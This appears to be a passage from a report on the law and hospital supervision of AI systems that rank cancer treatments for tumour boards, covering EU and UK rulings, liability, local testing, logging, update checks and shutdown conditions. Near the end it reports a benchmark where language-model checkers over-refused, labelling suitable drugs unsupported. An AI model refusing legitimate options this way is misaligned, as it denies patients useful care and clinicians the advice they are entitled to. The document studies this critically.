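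A ranked list of treatments may fall under Article 22 even when a doctor signs off on the choice, because of a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave her a low score. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the duty to explain the score would fall on the bank, which lacked the information to do so, rather than on the agency.

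In February 2025 the court decided what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A formula alone would not be enough, although showing how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests.

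Both rulings concerned credit, so their effect on hospitals is unsettled. A tumour board that forms its own view before seeing the system's ranking is unlikely to be making an automated decision. That is harder to argue for a doctor who has no specialist support and approves the first option every time. The hospital would need evidence that the doctor's review could have changed the result. A record of overrides would help, though a low override rate might only mean that the ranking was good.

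Article 22 would most clearly apply if software sorted patients before the meeting into those who need discussion and those who go straight onto a standard pathway, and nobody checked the second group. The software would then in effect have decided who gets a specialist's opinion.

A hospital might reply that the patient makes the final decision by giving consent. That argument works better for the options she heard about than for a treatment that the software left out and nobody offered her. Even where Article 22 does not apply, she can normally ask for a copy of her personal data, which would include a ranked list stored in her record.

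### United Kingdom: device rules under review

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device under regulations from 2002, which follow older EU law. These rules put much software in the lowest class, which manufacturers can certify themselves. Northern Ireland follows the EU's newer device regulation, so a system that ranks treatments could need a notified body's assessment there but perhaps not in Great Britain.

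HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents to a recent consultation disagreed that this framework was sufficient to ensure safety. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

The commission that ran the consultation published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares one of them to British learner drivers' L-plates. New models would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation only after proving safe in practice. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, public information about incidents, stronger enforcement powers and a proportionate way to tell patients when AI is part of their care. These recommendations are not law, and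 MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promises a separate response from across government.

British data protection law has moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general restriction on automated decisions but kept a stricter one for decisions that use health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement, so a decision may still count as solely automated if a doctor only clicks "approve".

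### Consent after Montgomery

The most important British rule for the consultation is that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The UK Supreme Court set out this rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was small, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was left with severe disabilities.

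Losing her natural voice is plainly a material risk for the patient who phones her sister every Sunday. An oncologist who offered her only surgery because it came first on the list could not use the software's ranking by survival as a defence.

In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court limited the duty to mention alternatives. Doctors need not discuss a treatment they judge unsuitable if a responsible body of medical opinion would support that judgement. A treatment therefore doesn't become a reasonable alternative just because software listed it, and the team can reject an unsuitable suggestion without telling the patient. But a doctor who failed to mention an option only because the software omitted it could hardly claim to have judged it unsuitable.

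Neither case settles whether doctors must tell patients about the software itself. *Montgomery* concerns the risks of treatments, and doctors do not normally describe every tool they use. A patient could argue that a reasonable person would want to know that software had ranked her options, especially if the hospital knew the software performed badly for patients like her. The ethical case for telling her does not depend on whether the law requires it.

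### Who may be liable

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally must prove that the care fell below the standard of a competent professional and that this caused harm. British courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way and whether that practice stands up to logical analysis. American standards vary by state but also compare the doctor with competent colleagues. Under these standards, whether the team responded reasonably to the software's recommendation matters more than the recommendation itself.

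| | Bad suggestion | Good suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Team follows it | Should a competent team have noticed the error? | Usually no claim, even if the patient does badly |
| Team ignores it | No harm from the suggestion, though the team's own choice could still be negligent | Did the team have a defensible reason for its own choice? |

Suppose the woman with failing kidneys had received cisplatin and lost more of her kidney function. Her easiest claim would be against the doctor who prescribed it, or the hospital as the doctor's employer, because competent doctors check kidney function before giving the drug. Relying on the software's list, which showed no reason to avoid cisplatin, would be a weak defence. The hospital might also be at fault in its own right if it knew the software couldn't read scanned pages and had not warned anyone.

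She could also sue the supplier, which will soon become easier in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on negligence claims involving AI, so each country's law still governs those claims.

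British product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied online. American courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. The FDA exemption may leave a supplier with less protection against lawsuits. Federal law blocks many state claims against the makers of devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of approval, but this protection does not cover a ranked list that never went through approval.

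The law is least settled when doctors ignore a good suggestion. A board that chose a standard treatment for sound reasons would usually have a good defence today, because no trial has shown that ranked lists improve patients' outcomes. If a system proved consistently more accurate than specialists, courts might come to expect doctors to consult it, or at least to explain why they disagreed with it. A patient who never heard of a better drug would still have to prove that the drug would probably have changed her outcome.

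It is also unclear how a court would divide responsibility within a tumour board. The treating clinician is accountable for the treatment, but a radiologist may have misread the scan, or the person who prepared the AI summary may have made a mistake. The court would need to know which version of the software the board used, what it showed and why the board followed or rejected its output. Recording a reason, such as the kidney result and its source, would help the board defend its decision. Recording only that the AI agreed could help the patient's case.

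## How a hospital should supervise the system in use

Somebody has to review the cases of many patients, starting before the hospital buys the system. A board that records its reasons can defend one decision, but it can't tell from one patient whether the software has begun to leave out a drug or whether colleagues have stopped checking its lists.

### A stated purpose and a named owner

The hospital should first write down what the system is for. "Supports cancer decisions" is too vague because it excludes no cancer patients. A more useful statement would be "suggests first treatments for adults with newly diagnosed laryngeal cancer, for discussion at the weekly head and neck meeting". That rules out emergencies and patients whose cancer has returned. The hospital can also exclude anyone whose record lacks a cancer stage or a recent kidney test result. The software should enforce these exclusions,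 since a coordinator preparing 50 cases won't remember them all.

Krollmann and colleagues suggest that reliable advice may require compulsory fields on the referral form, standard prompts and a fixed set of reference documents instead of open web searches. A fixed set of documents also makes supervision easier, because the hospital knows which edition of a guideline the software used.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (2025) is guidance for American hospitals from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). It recommends that a designated person with technology expertise lead the use of AI. A clinician who treats the disease should also be responsible for the ranked list, because an engineer is unlikely to notice that a myeloma drug is missing. That clinician needs paid time for the job and the authority to switch the system off the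 same day a problem is found.

The guidance also advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested the product, how they looked for bias and whether they will check it on patients like the hospital's own. The contract should state how much notice the supplier will give before an update and whether the hospital can keep the old version while it tests the new one.

### A local test on recent cases

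Software that worked well at other hospitals may still misread this hospital's referral letters. Before going live, the hospital could run it on 200 recent patients who fit its stated purpose, taking them in date order so that nobody can pick only the tidy records. If a fault affects one patient in 50, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 will be affected (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

The software must receive each record as it stood before the board met. The current record contains the board's decision and perhaps the surgeon's report, so the software could copy the answer from it. It should receive scanned pages as scans. Specialists who did not attend the original meetings can then check each list for missing options, unsuitable options, wrong facts and a misleading order. The hospital should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, with a separate limit for errors that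 could cause serious harm. If the system passes, the hospital can run a silent trial on live cases.

### Who sees the list and what the log keeps

The team should see the system's ranked list only after recording its own view. A doctor on call at night with no specialist to ask should not see the list at all unless the hospital has tested the system in that situation.

The hospital also needs a rule for when a list expires. ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026) reports a conference discussion of a 34-year-old woman with rectal cancer. A revised pathology report put her tumour in a different genetic category, which raised the question of immunotherapy. Any list made before the revision would have been out of date. When an important new result arrives, the software should therefore hide the existing list until somebody runs the ranking again.

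*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record for every use of a medical AI model. Its nine fields cover the event's identifying details, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the input, intermediate material such as retrieved passages, the output, what happened afterwards, and feedback. For a ranked list, the hospital should also keep the board's first view, its final decision and the reason.

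They tried the format in four places, including an intensive care unit in Bern where software gave early warnings of circulatory and respiratory failure. Doctors had noticed frequent alarms just after admission. Logs from 212 admissions showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and the unit stopped sending those to doctors. The logs also showed that the software predicted lower risk the older a patient's last laboratory result was, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody at the bedside could see this fault. In effect, the software treated a lack of information as favorable, much as the cisplatin list did with the missing kidney result.

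### Why a tested system can get worse

A supplier that hosts the model can alter it without changing its name. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. In their own small test of Claude models on coding tasks, one function passed every check one day and failed one check the next day. They suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, though ordinary randomness could also explain it. A hospital would have the same difficulty telling an unannounced change from randomness.

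Guidelines change too, and adding the new text to the library may not be enough. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving each model the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9%. For example, an answer could give the new treatment but omit a condition on who should have it.

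After a guideline changes, the owner should remove the old edition from the library and rerun the cases whose answers ought to change. A small model, Qwen3-4B, kept outdated advice in about 9% to 11% of answers when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation or who was eligible, compared with 3% when it added a new recommendation. An instruction to prioritize the revised text reduced outdated advice overall from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not clearly increase the share of answers that fully incorporated the revision. In a selected sample of 300 answers, two clinicians judged only 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect.

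The hospital's drug list can change independently of the system, when a drug runs short or a regulator approves a new one. A fixed rule that was right when it was written may block a suitable drug two months later.

A change in the patients can also affect the system's performance, for example if the hospital takes over a service for frailer people. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites studies in which models for heart surgery and kidney injury performed worse over time. Such models learn from a defined group of past patients. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that a general language model need not decline in the same way, because its developers never fitted it to one hospital's patients. They still expect it to behave differently across populations, in ways that are hard to predict. The owner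 should therefore compare results by age, fitness, disease stage and ethnic group, even if overall performance is steady.

### An update tested on 200 fixed cases

Suppose the supplier offers a new version and the hospital reruns its 200 test cases. Specialists mark each list as acceptable or unacceptable without knowing which version produced it.

| | New version acceptable | New version unacceptable |
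|---|---|---|
| Old version acceptable | 148 | 12 |
| Old version unacceptable | 4 | 36 |

The old version was acceptable in 160 cases (80%) and the new one in 152 (76%), a net fall of 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, which compares two results on the same cases, uses only the 16 that changed. If the update made no difference overall, each of these would be as likely to improve as to worsen, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4:

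p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) ÷ 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.08

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 improvements among 16 cases. The fall is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and a supplier might present this as proof that the update is safe.

Before a hospital accepts an update to the system, somebody has to read every case in which the treatment list got worse and find out what went wrong. A significance test that compares how many cases worsened and improved can't replace this reading, because it gives a dangerous error the same weight as a trivial one. If 12 cases worsened and 12 improved, the p-value would be 1, but 12 lists would still be worse than before. Three of those 12 might recommend cisplatin for patients with failing kidneys, which would be reason enough to reject the update. All 12 might concern patients over 80, or most might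 be borderline lists that another specialist would have accepted.

Some differences between the old and new versions' results will be due to chance. Running the old version twice on the same cases shows how many to expect. The hospital still needs to review any case where the new version did worse, because an error that appears in one run out of five will reach some patients.

Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, so that a better average can't hide worse performance on one of them. They admit that they chose their own thresholds by intuition. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding new cases to the fixed test cases and measuring how often the type of response changes, for example from an answer to a referral for human review. This measure would miss a change from one drug to another, so specialists also have to mark the content of the responses.

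### What a falling override rate can mean

Hospitals can easily count how often the board overrides the list. Kellogg and colleagues propose acceptance and edit rates, among other measures, and classify them as user preference. That label is sensible because the rates don't measure whether the advice was right.

Suppose the list's first choice is unsuitable for 20% of patients. The board overrides 80% of these unsuitable choices and 5% of the suitable ones, so its override rate is 20%. The table shows two ways this rate could fall to 11%.

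| For every 1,000 patients | At the start | Better advice | Weaker scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable first choices | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Share of these the board catches | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| Total overrides | 200 | 110 | 110 |
| Unsuitable choices the board follows | 40 | 16 | 130 |

The override rate is the same in the last two columns, but the board follows eight times as many unsuitable choices when scrutiny weakens.

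When a board follows the system's list more often, a hospital can use blinded review to check whether the advice has improved or the board's scrutiny has weakened. Each month, the hospital draws a random sample of cases, including those where the board followed the list. Specialists from outside the board read the full record and judge the decision without knowing what the list recommended. For example, 100 cases where the board followed the list might contain about 2 unsuitable decisions if the advice had improved and about 15 if scrutiny had weakened.

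The hospital can also keep the list hidden for a random tenth of patients until the board has made its final decision. Reviewers can grade the hidden lists to learn whether the advice has really improved, and grade the board's decisions to learn whether its unaided judgement has declined.

The owner should also compare the list with the views the board forms before opening it. If they match more often than they used to, the system's advice may have improved, or the board may have learned to predict it. If they differ as often as before but the board now changes its view to follow the list more often, the owner should ask why.

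### Whether software can check the software

Blinded review takes specialists' time, so a hospital may want another program to screen the lists first. Kellogg and colleagues suggest automatic screening, with people reviewing the cases it flags, but warn that people must also check the screening program regularly.

*OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers on 500 invented lung cancer cases. Each case included a recommendation like those a molecular tumour board makes, matching a drug to a genetic change in the tumour. The checker had to label the drug as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge from the information given. "Partially supported" meant that the drug suited the tumour but an oncologist needed to consider something about the patient, such as frailty.

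The language models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, each with four kinds of prompt. They approved at most 2.2% of the unsupported drugs. But they correctly labelled only 0 to 10 of the 60 partially supported cases, depending on the set-up. The researchers call this failure over-refusal, and its rate ranged from 83.3% to 100%.

The name is misleading because the definition also includes cases where the checker approved the drug outright. The most accurate language model set-up wrongly called 29 of the 60 unsupported and the other 31 fully supported. Calling a drug unsupported could deny a patient a useful drug, while calling it fully supported could expose a frail patient to it without the necessary caution. The set-up scored 90.1 out of 100 for safety, so a hospital that looked only at the total would have missed these mistakes.

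The researchers' rule-based checker labelled 56 of the 60 correctly and scored 92.4. The same people designed its rules and the benchmark's answers, which favoured it. When the researchers withheld information about five genetic profiles, its accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 47.9%, mostly because it classed supported drugs as impossible to judge. A hospital that let its drug list go out of date could expect similar needless refusals.

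Two oncologists who labelled 50 of the cases disagreed on 16, often about whether the record contained enough information. The hospital must itself decide how much information is enough before it uses software to enforce that standard.

### A breast cancer system that runs inside the hospital

Running the model on its own equipment protects a hospital from updates made without its knowledge. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (Dhiman, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for breast cancer meetings in Hull, England, that runs entirely on one small computer. It transcribes the discussion, extracts each case, retrieves passages from national guidelines and suggests treatments. Its developers built it with medical device rules in mind but have tested it only on simulated meetings.

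The test covered six cases, with 66 possible interventions for each. The local model, MedGemma, identified 32% of the interventions the experts had marked as needed, and ChatGPT-5.2 identified 14%, with "not enough information" counted as a no. Counting it as a yes raises those figures to 83% and 91%, so MedGemma's advantage depends on the scoring. MedGemma's accuracy was 83.6%, but a program that always answered no would have scored about 90%.

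Monitoring only the word error rate can hide a decline in how well a system transcribes important clinical terms. In one recording, new settings reduced the word error rate from 62% to 49%, but the share of important clinical terms captured fell from 31% to 28%. Dhiman and colleagues recommend monitoring those terms and whether the guidelines are current. With a local system, the hospital is responsible for this monitoring and for installing and testing updates.

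### Incidents and switching off

Staff should report near misses as well as injuries. For example, they should report the suggestion of cisplatin for the woman with failing kidneys, even though she never received the drug. They should identify the log entry and explain who noticed the error and how. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a form for incidents and near misses, which a small hospital could use instead of designing its own.

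The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to report problems through their existing safety reporting systems and to share de-identified details with an independent organisation. They want sharing to be voluntary, partly to avoid new regulation. But hospitals with the worst problems may be the least willing to report them. Omissions will also go unreported unless staff report them when they later learn that the list left out a suitable drug.

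The hospital should agree the conditions for switching off before it switches on. The owner should stop the lists if:

- the supplier has changed the model and the hospital has not tested the new version
- the log has stopped recording
- one patient's information appears in another patient's list
- a serious error could affect other patients and nobody has found the cause
- blinded review finds more serious errors than the agreed limit
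- the owner has left and nobody has taken over.

While the system is suspended, the board can go back to its ordinary meeting, which is easier if it has kept deciding some cases without the ranked list. Somebody must also search the log for other patients affected by the same fault, starting with those who have not yet begun treatment. If the hospital withdraws the system for good, it should keep the logs, because a patient may ask about a decision years later.

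### Money behind the system and its content

The owner and the people who choose the system should declare any shares, fees or research funding from the supplier. The contract should require the supplier to disclose who pays for the product and its content, and should forbid it to let drug companies pay for a place on the list, much as an opioid maker paid for Practice Fusion's alerts.

An analyst can use the log to check independently how often each company's drug comes first among options that the guideline treats as equal, and whether that number jumps after an update. A jump may have an innocent cause, such as a new trial, but the supplier should be able to name it.

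Research on supervision needs the same scrutiny. Some of the researchers who proposed the standard log work for Google, Microsoft or the medical records company Epic, and these companies could benefit from a standard that suits their products. A regional cancer alliance funded the Hull study. The study's researchers declared no competing interests, but one of them also checked the reference transcripts.

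### What professional guidance covers

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance covers all health AI, so it leaves many details to the hospital.

| Duty | Joint Commission and CHAI |
|---|---|
| Clinical owner | A designated lead with technology expertise, and clinical expertise on the team as appropriate |
| Local test | Recommended, without a number of cases or a pass mark |
| Updates | Communication with the supplier about changes that may need an extra check |
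| Log of each list and decision | Not specified |
| Override rates | Not specified |
| Incidents | Internal reporting and voluntary, de-identified sharing |
| Conditions for switching off | Not specified |
| Sponsored content | Not specified |

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this guidance, DHInsights (2026) reported. The certification assesses how a hospital governs AI, not individual products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. It therefore doesn't show that a particular treatment list is accurate.

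ESMO's guidance of October 2025 covers only language models in cancer care. It contains 23 consensus statements, according to AlphaGalileo's *ESMO publishes first guidance on the safe use of Large Language Models*. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* explains that 20 experts divided the uses into tools for patients, tools for clinicians and background systems in hospitals. One product can belong to more than one group. A ranked list for the tumour board is a tool for clinicians, but a version on the patient's phone is a tool for patients and needs separate supervision.

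### The staff time it takes

Supervision takes hours from people who are already short of time. The table gives a rough estimate of those hours for a hypothetical team that discusses 50 patients a week for 50 weeks a year.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Checking key facts against original documents | 5 minutes for each of 2,500 patients | 208 |
| Recording the first view and final reason | 1 minute for each patient | 42 |
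| Blinded review | 120 cases, two specialists, 15 minutes each | 60 |
| Testing updates | Four updates, 200 cases, 5 minutes each | 67 |

That comes to about 377 hours, not counting training, incident investigations or the owner's other work. More than half of that time is for checking facts, and a careful team would do some of this checking anyway. The hospital should subtract these hours from any time the supplier claims the system saves.

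Kellogg and colleagues suggest that smaller organisations may manage with basic safeguards, simple sampling and manual review. That seems reasonable for discharge letters, but riskier for treatment lists in a hospital with no specialist to review the sample. Such a hospital could share test cases and reviewers with a larger cancer centre. If its staff still don't have time to supervise the system, it should use the system for fewer patients or not buy it.
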